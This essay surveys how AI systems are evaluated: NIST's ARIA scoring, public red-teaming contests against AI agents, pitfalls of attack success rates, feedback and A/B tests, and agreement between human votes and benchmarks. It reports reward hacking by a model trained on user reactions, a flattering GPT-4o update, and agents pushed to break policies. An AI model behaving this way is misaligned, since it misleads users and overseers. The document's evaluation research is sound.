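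After calibration, the number of violations fell by almost three quarters, but the number of judgments also fell, from 964 to 267. Violations dropped from 29% to 18% of definite answers, but they had made up only 19% of all 964 original judgments. Calibration therefore made the applications look much safer only if an evaluator leaves out the cases that annotators couldn't settle.

### Working out a CoRIx score

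NIST combines the annotators' labels and the testers' answers in its Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. The index runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation for three of the applications. NIST summarises the answers to each question, then the questions for each group of people, then the groups at each testing level. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores.

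For the TV Spoilers application, field testers' answers gave scores of 5.00 for unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying information, each equivalent to choosing 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Their answers gave scores of 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. The median of these five scores is 5.00. The mean of the annotators' seven scores for the same level is 3.58, and the average of that mean and the field testers' median is 4.29.

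| Testing level | Annotators | Testers | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset prompts | 2.29 | none | 2.29 |
| Red-teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |

The application's overall score is 4.29, its field testing score, because that is the highest. This matches the method Greenberg and colleagues describe, which uses means below the top step, except for some medians in field testing. The published figures are consistent with taking the median of the field testers' answers and the mean of the annotators' answers.

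Using the median instead of the mean had a large effect. The mean of the field testers' five scores is 3.33, because it includes the good marks for accuracy and safety, which the median does not reflect. With the mean, the testers would have appeared slightly less critical than the annotators instead of much more critical. The field-testing score would have dropped to 3.46, below the red-teaming score, and the overall score to 3.55.

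Taking the highest level is cautious, since good results at two levels can't offset a bad one at the third. But the largest of three uncertain numbers tends to overstate the true maximum, especially when one of them is based on little data. After the testing was over, NIST also chose which questions would count towards the score. In future, it plans to choose them while it designs the questions, which would make the results less likely to influence the formula.

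### When testers, annotators and preset prompts disagree

The field testers of the TV application were lukewarm about its usefulness but strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers. Annotators who read the field-test transcripts gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations. People asking about a show they haven't seen may not recognise a spoiler. The testers were also asked only about spoilers, while the annotators counted harmless information that the chatbot withheld.

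The Meal Planner had the opposite pattern. It scored 6.30 on preset prompts about hamburgers, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing, so it did worse on scripted questions than with people who were trying to break it. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on isolated automated prompts, or the prompts may be unlike what people ask in practice. They also note that the high scores came from small samples.

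Missed faults can explain only part of the gap, because annotators read the transcripts from all three levels and still rated the dialogues from preset prompts much worse. On the five questions they answered at every level, their average scores (higher is worse) were 6.30 for preset prompts, 3.41 for red-teaming and 2.84 for field testing. The rest of the gap could come from the prompts, the way the script delivered them, or chance. An engineer could separate the first two by having people type the preset prompts into the chatbot themselves.

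The annotators' scores for low-value information also look odd because they barely differ between the three applications. In field testing, the applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, and in red-teaming all three scored 4.69. This similarity seems more likely to come from the annotators or the scoring than from three chatbots with different models and tasks happening to pad their answers equally.

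NIST warns against reading the overall scores, 2.88 for travel, 4.29 for television and 6.30 for meals, as a ranking. Each score belongs to a different application doing a different task, and none comes with a margin of error.

### What a field test can show

NIST designed ARIA's field testing to reveal whether, how often and for whom an interaction contributed to a good or bad effect. Estimating how often an effect occurs requires many participants. Greenberg and colleagues' scores draw on answers from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. If none of 19 independent users experienced a harm, its true rate could still be as high as 15%, with 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in a thousand, an evaluator would need about 3,000 users.

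A small field test is better than a test made of finished prompts at showing what people do with a system. A tenant using it to write a letter might paste in her landlord's last three messages, ask whether she should pay the arrears before the rent, and abandon the letter halfway through. Finished prompts would capture none of this. The field test can be small because an evaluator needs to see such behaviour only once to know that it happens.

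ARIA's testers were also working from imagined needs, with instructions that began "Suppose you want to". Someone planning a pretend trip has less reason to check the train times than someone who will take the train. NIST asked testers whether they would cook the meal, which measures only their intentions. To learn about outcomes, NIST would have to ask them later whether they had cooked it and whether it had made anyone ill.

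### Opening red-teaming to the public

Developers have often done their red-teaming in-house or with experts they picked. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nonprofit Humane Intelligence opened red-teaming for ARIA to every adult living in the United States. The exercise enrolled 457 people and ran as a capture-the-flag contest, a format from computer security in which players compete to complete set challenges. The organisers chose the team for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. That team met at a security conference in October 2024 to attack office software from four developers and judge whether NIST's Generative AI Profile was a useful guide to the risks.

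Members of the public may notice things that experts don't. *Reality Check*, a 2025 paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, gives the example of systems that fail across cultures or languages, and stresses that these participants need no experience of attacking systems. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran an exercise to look for bias in nine countries and languages. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the exercise's data was useful for building new benchmarks.

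A much larger contest in 2025 tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database. Zou, Lin and colleagues report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also published. From March 8 to April 6, almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces and services. Each scenario set a policy for the agent and defined what counted as breaking it, such as disclosing a patient's records. The organisers hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes. An automated judge assessed each attempt first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

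Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

### Why a count of successes is not a failure rate

The competition's success rate depends on what is counted. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, as did 12.7% of sessions, in which a participant could try several times. Counted by target, the rate was 100%, because participants got every model to commit every kind of violation at least once. None of these rates is the chance that an agent will break its policy for an ordinary customer.

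The participants were trying to cause failures, were paid when they succeeded and repeated what worked. Their skill also changed during the month. OpenAI's o3 was added late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* cautions that this may have inflated the model's measured failure rate.

An estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use needs to account for how often people send each kind of prompt. Suppose red-teamers press the tenant's chatbot until it misstates the notice period, and succeed in 30% of conversations. If one in 500 ordinary users' conversations is like that, and the chatbot makes the mistake in 0.5% of the others, the overall rate is 0.002 × 30% + 0.998 × 0.5%, or about 0.56%. About 89% of those failures come from conversations without such pressure, which the red-teamers did not measure.

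Attack success rates are hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine an earlier study in which one attack method scored 89% against a model and another scored 31%. The comparison couldn't show which method was better, because the first produced 392 responses for each harmful request and submitted the most promising one, while the second produced only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

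Errors by the judge can also create a difference between equally safe systems. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which one of two equally safe systems looks much worse than the other, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Attacks on each system actually succeed 50% of the time. For system A, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. For system B, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%.

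Some prompts used to test for harmful answers are flawed, because answering them may not be wrong. One set of 160 "harmful" prompts, widely used for comparing models, includes a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one prompt among the set's ten about political activities where a helpful answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy.

These objections apply when red-teaming is used as measurement. As Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, much red-teaming aims only to prove that a failure is possible, and one confirmed case is enough to do that. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, because a different team, or the same team with another week, might have found one.

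### "Security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued that red-teaming came close to security theatre, a safety measure that reassures people without protecting them much, when companies and governments offered it as an answer to every risk. They studied six exercises from the early years of chatbots, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers.

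A review that covered six red-teaming exercises found little agreement on what red-teaming was. Some teams looked for specific dangers to national security, and others looked for anything "harmful". Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to return to whatever kind of failure was easiest to produce, so harder risks could go untested. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

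That last finding is the most striking, but it doesn't prove that the exercises were for show. A developer that finds a flaw can fix it and then release the model, and the companies did propose or adopt fixes. However, Feffer and colleagues note that the companies often published too little for outsiders to judge whether the fixes had worked. The researchers found the six cases in public sources, so these may not represent what companies did in private. In every case, red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues wanted clearer rules, and other evaluations alongside red-teaming.

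Microsoft's staff, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), accept that some scepticism about red-teaming is healthy and respond with case studies from their own work. They argue that red-teamers attack a whole product, as a real adversary would, whereas safety benchmarks usually test the model alone. Kennedy and colleagues present public exercises as a remedy for two common complaints, that in-house teams are too uniform and that general lists of harms don't fit local conditions.

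A more varied team should find more kinds of failure, but it has no more power over the release than the old team had. *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), from the research institute Data & Society, comes closer to answering that part of the criticism. It says red-teaming works best when the flaws it looks for are well defined and outside groups have access to the system, and that organisations must commit resources to fixing what it finds. The developer of the tenant's chatbot could announce in advance that it will delay the release if red-teamers can get the chatbot to give a false eviction deadline in more than a set number of ordinary-looking conversations. Outsiders could then see whether the result had any effect.

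### Consulting the public

Consultations ask people what a system should do, or what worries them about it, and participants may never use it. In a focus group, a moderator leads a discussion among a handful of people. A group of eight tenants might raise a concern the developer had never considered, such as that a letter offering instalments could count as admitting the debt. But eight people can't show how common the concern is, and one confident speaker can sway the rest. A survey can estimate how common it is if the respondents resemble tenants in general. But a survey covers only what its designers thought to ask, so it makes sense to hold the focus group first and base the questions on what people said.

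An organization can easily hold a consultation and ignore the answers, so it is important to check whether they changed a decision. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) documents one case in unusual detail. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

The participants didn't read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

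These results do not show that the public supports 80% of the Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the reasoning model had already been trained on human preference data, so it could have matched the participants' preferences even where the Spec left the answer open.

OpenAI's researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. They tried having a model write the proposals and having a researcher write them after reading people's explanations. The researcher was slower but noticed things the model missed, for example that participants would want an assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

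By OpenAI's own account, the consultation changed a decision, but the extent of its influence is harder to establish. Some proposals only clarified what the Spec already meant, and OpenAI was less willing to alter rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. In its review, OpenAI also took account of product changes already under way, so outsiders can't tell which amendments it would have made anyway. The company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

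There is good reason not to adopt every majority preference, because participants judged single conversations, and a permissive rule that seems sensible in one conversation could allow political manipulation on a large scale. But adopting only some preferences also meant that OpenAI made the final decision, including which objections counted. Amending a rule also doesn't ensure that the model follows it, so someone has to check, for example by running the disputed prompts again on the next version.

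### Feedback buttons and A/B tests

After a release, a developer can collect feedback from people who are using the product for their own purposes. The simplest tool is thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. They cost almost nothing and can help the developer find conversations worth reading, but few people press them, and those who do may not be typical users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers satisfy the user. If one satisfied user in 50 presses thumbs-up and one dissatisfied user in 10 presses thumbs-down, the developer gets 18 positive clicks and 10 negative ones, which is 64% approval when the real figure is 90%.

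An A/B test avoids part of this problem. The developer randomly assigns users to the current version (A) or a new one (B) and compares what they do. The two groups should differ only by chance, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. If people's clicking habits are the same in both groups, the bias in the button feedback affects A and B equally. But the comparison becomes biased if version B changes who clicks, for instance by asking happy users for a thumbs-up.

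*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test of three versions in a live chat product. The researchers had built a model to predict which answers would earn a "Love" reaction, and had trained two new versions to score well on its predictions, one moderately and one aggressively. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one, and the increase was greatest in emotional conversations, such as relationship support and companionship. Judged by reactions alone, the aggressive version would have been the one to release, but it also showed reward hacking, meaning it had learned to raise its score in ways the developers didn't intend.

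Such tests need many users because the events they count are rare. If 1% of messages received a Love reaction, detecting a 9.7% increase (to 1.097%) with 90% power would take about 230,000 messages for each version. It would take more in practice, because messages from the same person aren't independent. The developer of a popular product can collect that many quickly, but an outside evaluator usually can't, and also can't assign the product's users to versions.

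A/B tests give strong evidence about cause and effect, but only for outcomes the product records. It can record that the tenant copied the letter, gave it a heart and came back the next day, but not whether she kept the flat. A version that merely reassures her could improve all three measures. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users. An A/B test also exposes real people to the new version, so a developer shouldn't use one to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

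For that reason developers run other tests first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixed test sets before release, to catch known failures, and monitoring afterwards, to catch unforeseen ones. Where possible, the same automatic checks should run at both stages. If the chatbot states the debt correctly in 98% of test letters but only 91% of real ones, the developer knows to look for things tenants are typing that the test set left out.

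## Do human judgments and benchmark scores agree?

Human judgments and benchmark scores usually agree on which models are strong and which are weak, but how closely they agree varies a lot between benchmarks. Researchers often measure this agreement with a rank correlation, ρ, which compares how two measures rank the same models. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means neither helps predict the other.

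### Ten models, judged both ways

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same base model, which NVIDIA had trained on text but not yet turned into an assistant. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Each agent chose its own data and wrote its own training code, with a limit of six days, 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 for calls to AI models.

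The researchers ran the ten finished models on 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and four for safety. The scores were on different scales, so they expressed each one as a share of the distance from the base model to NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA itself had made from the same base:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base score)

A model's overall progress is its median progress over 12 capability benchmarks. The median excludes four others because NVIDIA Instruct's scores on them were too close to the base model's for dividing by the difference to mean much. The best model, trained by GPT-6 Astra, reached 76%, and the weakest reached 32%.

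To collect human judgments, the researchers ran a site much like Arena's Battle Mode for four days, at a conference in San Francisco and online. They counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and dropped every vote from browsers whose votes mostly failed this check. They also planted battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 tests. The researchers kept 1,291 of the 1,685 ordinary votes, but used only 795 in the ratings because they excluded battles in which the models could search the web.

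Overall progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. Single benchmarks ranged from near-perfect agreement to none.

| Benchmark | Task | ρ with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Real users' requests, graded by an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Hard user prompts, graded by an LLM judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | 0.82 |
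| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. A model's median answer length correlated at 0.78 with its rating, so length alone would have predicted the human ranking about as well as the 12 benchmarks did. Some of the short answers probably deserved to lose, though. The lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers under 150 characters about a fifth of the time.

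### How little ten models can establish

With only ten models, two unrelated measures will have a correlation beyond ±0.65 about one time in twenty, so anyone who checks 20 benchmarks should expect one to pass that threshold by luck. The approximate 95% interval around the overall correlation of 0.73 is 0.2 to 0.9. For AIME's correlation of 0.10, it is about −0.6 to 0.7, so the experiment doesn't establish that people are indifferent to mathematical ability.

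A single model can also change the correlation substantially. The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3, which had learned to reason at length, solved two thirds of the AIME problems, far more than any other, but ranked eighth of ten with voters. Excluding it raises the correlation between the published AIME scores and the voters' ranking from 0.10 to 0.45. Eight of the ten models solved fewer than four of the 30 problems, so differences of one or two problems determined most of the AIME ranking.

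WildBench's correlation of 0.95 with human ratings is much more reliable. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it, and the correlation was still 0.79 when the researchers repeated the comparison with new models.

### Retraining on the votes

Those new models came from a second stage, in which each agent received its own model's 213 to 276 accepted battles, with the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. The new models then went through the same benchmarks and a second arena. No battle paired an old model with a new one, so Huang and colleagues compared each model's distance from NVIDIA Instruct, which was in both arenas.

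With style control, eight of the ten models narrowed the gap, and the median gain for all ten was 28 points. Benchmark progress rose by a median of 2 points. The changes on the two measures had a correlation of −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten models. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 points in human ratings and 4 on benchmarks, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers about as long as before, so one agent was not quite right to conclude that length was "the only lever" on votes.

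Both main results are uncertain. NVIDIA Instruct's rating in the first arena had a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200, and any error in that rating shifts all ten comparisons in the same direction. If the first arena overrated NVIDIA Instruct by just 15 points, only five models really gained on it. The correlation of −0.19 has an interval from about −0.7 to 0.5, and most models' benchmark progress had changed so little that there was little to correlate. The agents also had extra training time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the votes.

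The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters but also became much more willing to give harmful help. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how useful a model's answers to harmful requests are, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The votes do not seem to be the cause, since this agent trained its model on the model's own answers to public prompts and not on its battles. Three other models clearly improved on the same test. The agents' instructions never mentioned safety, and presumably few voters asked for anything dangerous, so the change did not show in the ratings.

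### More votes, or more models

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgments with scores on 160 benchmarks. For the human judgments, 2,104 paid annotators compared four Llama 2 chat models with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, with at least three annotators for each. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human scores. But on safety and adversarial prompts, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower human scores, and on language help and open-ended questions the two had no clear relation.

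The annotators judged only four models. These differed mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so any measures that improve with size will correlate with each other. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated measures have a one in 24 chance of ranking them identically. More annotators would make each model's score more precise but wouldn't solve either problem.

In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) started with 4,576 models but had no human votes on them. They used reward models instead, which are programs trained on preference data to score answers. Among the largest models, unweighted benchmark scores put 54% of pairs in the same order as one reward model's helpfulness scores, barely better than chance. Weighting each benchmark question, with weights learned from other models' results, raised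 the figure to 78%. The benchmarks evidently contained information about preferences that equal weighting had hidden. With a different reward model, the figures were 48% and 62%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on which reward model is used.

### Why the two disagree

A benchmark may test a different skill from the one raters care about. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that benchmarks in Basque ranked models much as Basque voters did, with correlations above 0.80. English benchmarks had no significant correlation with the same votes, and Spanish ones had none on average. The closest matches included tests originally written in Basque. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.86 between scores on Estonian exams and human ratings. Huang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for their own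 results, because most benchmarks test one skill, while voters judged whole answers to questions they had asked.

Format requirements can hide a model's skill. On GPQA, the scoring program looks for a last line with the word "Answer" and a letter. The Step-trained model left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. A human reader could have found the answer in the text. The MiniMax-trained model also began leaving out the line in the second stage, which explains much of its 18-point fall in benchmark progress. The arena had a format requirement too, a limit on answer length, and the Muse-trained model sometimes reached it while reasoning, before it had answered.

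Voters' bias toward long, formatted answers explains little of the disagreement between human judgments and benchmark scores in RSI Arena. Style control cut the spread between the agents' models from 365 points to 208, but the correlation with benchmarks stayed almost the same. Biases that style control doesn't measure, such as a liking for flattery, could still explain some of the disagreement.

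The last explanation is noise, which lowers a correlation even when two measures capture exactly the same thing. A standard approximation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the votes × reliability of the benchmark)

where reliability is the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement. With reliabilities of 0.7 for the votes and 0.9 for the benchmark, a perfect true correlation would appear as 0.79.

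Rankings are noisiest when they are based on few votes. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall one was only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, but 0.43 with Elo ratings. People's tastes do differ, but the correlation probably changed so much with the formula because there were too few votes per person, which differences in taste can't explain.

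### LLM judges as a link

WildBench and Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks that best matched voters in RSI Arena, both use LLM judges, which run automatically but grade whole answers as a person does. Some of the agreement may come from a shared bias, because LLM judges, like voters, tend to favour longer answers. A high correlation with votes therefore can't establish that either the judges or the voters picked the better answers.

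To validate a judge, an evaluator has people label a sample of answers, runs the judge on the same sample and compares the results. The comparison can be answer by answer or model by model, and a judge may pass one and fail the other. Suppose advisers compare 100 pairs of tenants' letters and prefer model A's letter in 54. One judge agrees with them on 90 pairs, but all ten of its errors favour model B, so it prefers B by 56 to 44. Another judge agrees on only 70 pairs, but its errors fall equally on both sides, so it also prefers A by 54 to 46. Gutierrez and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges that did well on single examples sometimes ranked whole systems badly.

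LLM judges are better at sorting strong models from weak ones than at separating the leaders. *JudgeArena* (2026) replaced the human votes in 2,000 Arena battles among 20 models with votes from LLM judges. With the default judge, the models' ratings differed from the human ones by 54 points on average. Part of that difference may be noise from the small sample of votes, but it is larger than the gap between the first and fifteenth models on Arena's November leaderboard.

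The comparison procedure also affects agreement. To save work, evaluators often have an LLM judge compare every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), anchor-based rankings agreed with Arena's human ranking at an average Kendall's tau of 0.48, meaning about 74% of pairs came in the same order. Tau was 0.51 with Gemma 3 27B as the anchor and 0.43 with Athene V2 Chat. The same rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the rankings the judge produced when it compared every pair of models, so most of the disagreement with people didn't come from using an anchor.

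Judges also differ in how consistently they apply their own standards. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates the part of an evaluator's scoring that no stable set of preferences could explain. This unexplained error was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for people. GPT-4o was much more consistent than the people it might replace, though its judgments could still be consistently wrong. Human inconsistency also limits how closely any judge can match individual human labels.

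Evaluators can use the human labels they collect to improve an LLM judge. In *QQJ*, Veysi, Shamsinejadbabaki and colleagues (2026) had experts write scoring criteria and mark a small set of outputs, then adjusted the judge's prompt until its marks resembled the experts'. On text, the adjusted judge's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with expert ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for other LLM judges and 0.31 for word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE. The paper describes the experts' sample only as a subset of the outputs, so it is hard to know how reliable those figures are.

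K-Sort Eval, an automated counterpart to K-Sort Arena, has a judge rank a new model's picture together with four that people have already ranked. If the judge orders those four differently than people did, its ranking of the new picture counts for less. But Li and colleagues first removed votes that differed too much from the overall leaderboard. This filters out mistakes but also votes that reflect unusual taste, so a judge will agree better with the remaining votes than with voters in general.

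### People who audit the benchmark

Human judgment can also be used to evaluate the benchmark itself, as NIST's definition suggests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

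In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, but the 82 tasks are still 16% of all 500. If none of them were solvable from the description alone, a model that hadn't already learned the answers could score at most about 84%. The leading score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Some models also seemed to have learned answers already. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a required setting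 recalled from the software's release notes.

Three experts reviewed every task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, relied partly on that review when it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. The group now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website. Later reviewers had an advantage because they could use the failures of strong models to decide where to look.

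Tests can err in the other direction by passing work that people would reject. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three software projects, the people who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. To measure how consistent the maintainers were, METR included human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. The AI agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so the result is better evidence of how to interpret the score than of what the agents could do with feedback.

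METR also reviewed AI fixes that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected fix in only 1 of 27 tasks. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may not be real, because a fix can be wrong even when the test is flawed, and 27 tasks is a small sample.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In one task, according to The Decoder, the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. Engineers marked 249 of the 731 tasks as broken, while AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that were too lenient, which the engineers chose as the main fault more than twice as often as the other review did.

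### When the two point in different directions

When human judgments and benchmark scores disagree, either can be right. With the MiniMax-trained model, the benchmark revealed what voters had missed. In other cases, a reader is plainly right. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) presents a program that recites the 64 most common tokens in a body of text in a loop. Its output scored 29.4 on a popular metric of text quality, where lower is better, while human-written text scored 56.9. The metric measures how predictable the text is to another language model, and a fixed loop of common words is very predictable.

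Suppose model A does better on a benchmark of housing law, but advisers prefer model B's letters. The evaluator should first check that both differences are larger than chance would produce. If they are, the evaluator can read some of B's benchmark answers that were marked wrong to see whether B misunderstood the law or only left out the line that the scoring program checks for. To understand the advisers' preference, the evaluator can compare letters of similar length and ask the advisers for their reasons.

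If the disagreement remains after all this, both results may well be right, with A more accurate on the law and B better at writing letters. Averaging the two scores would hide that difference. B is probably the better choice if an adviser will correct the drafts before they go out. If tenants will send the letters unchecked, the evaluator should first have advisers verify the notice periods and sums in B's letters, because a tenant could lose her flat over a well-written letter with the wrong deadline.

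## Whose judgments are counted, and what does disagreement mean?

Suppose 60% of younger tenants prefer model A's letters and 80% of older tenants prefer model B's. If 70% of the voters are younger tenants, A gets 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48% of the votes, and loses. If 90% are younger, A gets 56% and wins. The winner changes when the share of younger voters passes 75%. The letters and the tenants' opinions are the same in both cases, so recruitment alone decides the ranking. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people wouldn't change the result.

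### Who takes part

Researchers know little about the people who vote on Arena. In roughly its first nine months, the site collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English, according to *Chatbot Arena*. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports an English share of 53% for votes from 2024 and 2025. Caoui describes the voters as researchers, engineers and early adopters, but the data don't include anyone's occupation. The data do include what people ask about, and maths and coding made up 21% of the English battles. Among ChatGPT users, the share of such requests fell from 12% to 5% between 2024 and 2025.

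Outsiders can't check much about who the voters are. LMArena, as the site was then called, said it shared conversations and votes but never personal information, although its privacy policy lists age and country of residence among the data it may collect. Researchers therefore often group voters by the language of their prompts.

The time of the vote matters too, because voters' standards change. Arena lets people declare both answers bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies almost 1.3 million votes on models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17% over the whole period, and their share for the same pair of models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. As far as network addresses can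 identify voters, the same people became harsher over time, and later arrivals were harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder prompts could produce the same pattern, but the rise persisted when the researchers controlled for difficulty.

In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so the change affected whether people found answers acceptable much more than which answer they preferred. An evaluator who asks tenants every year whether a letter is good enough to send should therefore include some letters from an unchanged model each time. Chen and colleagues estimated the shift from other unchanged models, and subtracting it reduced the average trend from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

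Participants in paid panels fill in a profile, so more is known about them, but these panels are skewed in their own ways. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. Outside the UK and the US, Prolific's workers were concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers set up 33 national studies to balance the regions. The final sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. Even the UK and US samples, which Prolific had matched to the census, were somewhat unrepresentative.

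### How far groups differ

PRISM's participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often on contested subjects. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among US participants, another fell seven in Asia and a third rose seven in Africa. These were among the largest shifts, and some were probably partly due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. People in different groups also raised different topics, but opinions still diverged when people asked the same thing, such as whether God exists.

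An earlier Google project, reported in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), had many people judge the same conversations. 173 raters in the US and India judged the safety of 990 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot, with each rater seeing only some of them. Another 123 raters, all in the US, each judged all 350 conversations in a second set. In that set, racial and ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard reliability score, and White raters by the share who chose the most popular answer.

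The largest recent study is HUMAINE, by Prolific's own researchers (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026). They had 23,404 people in the UK and the US compare 28 models, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

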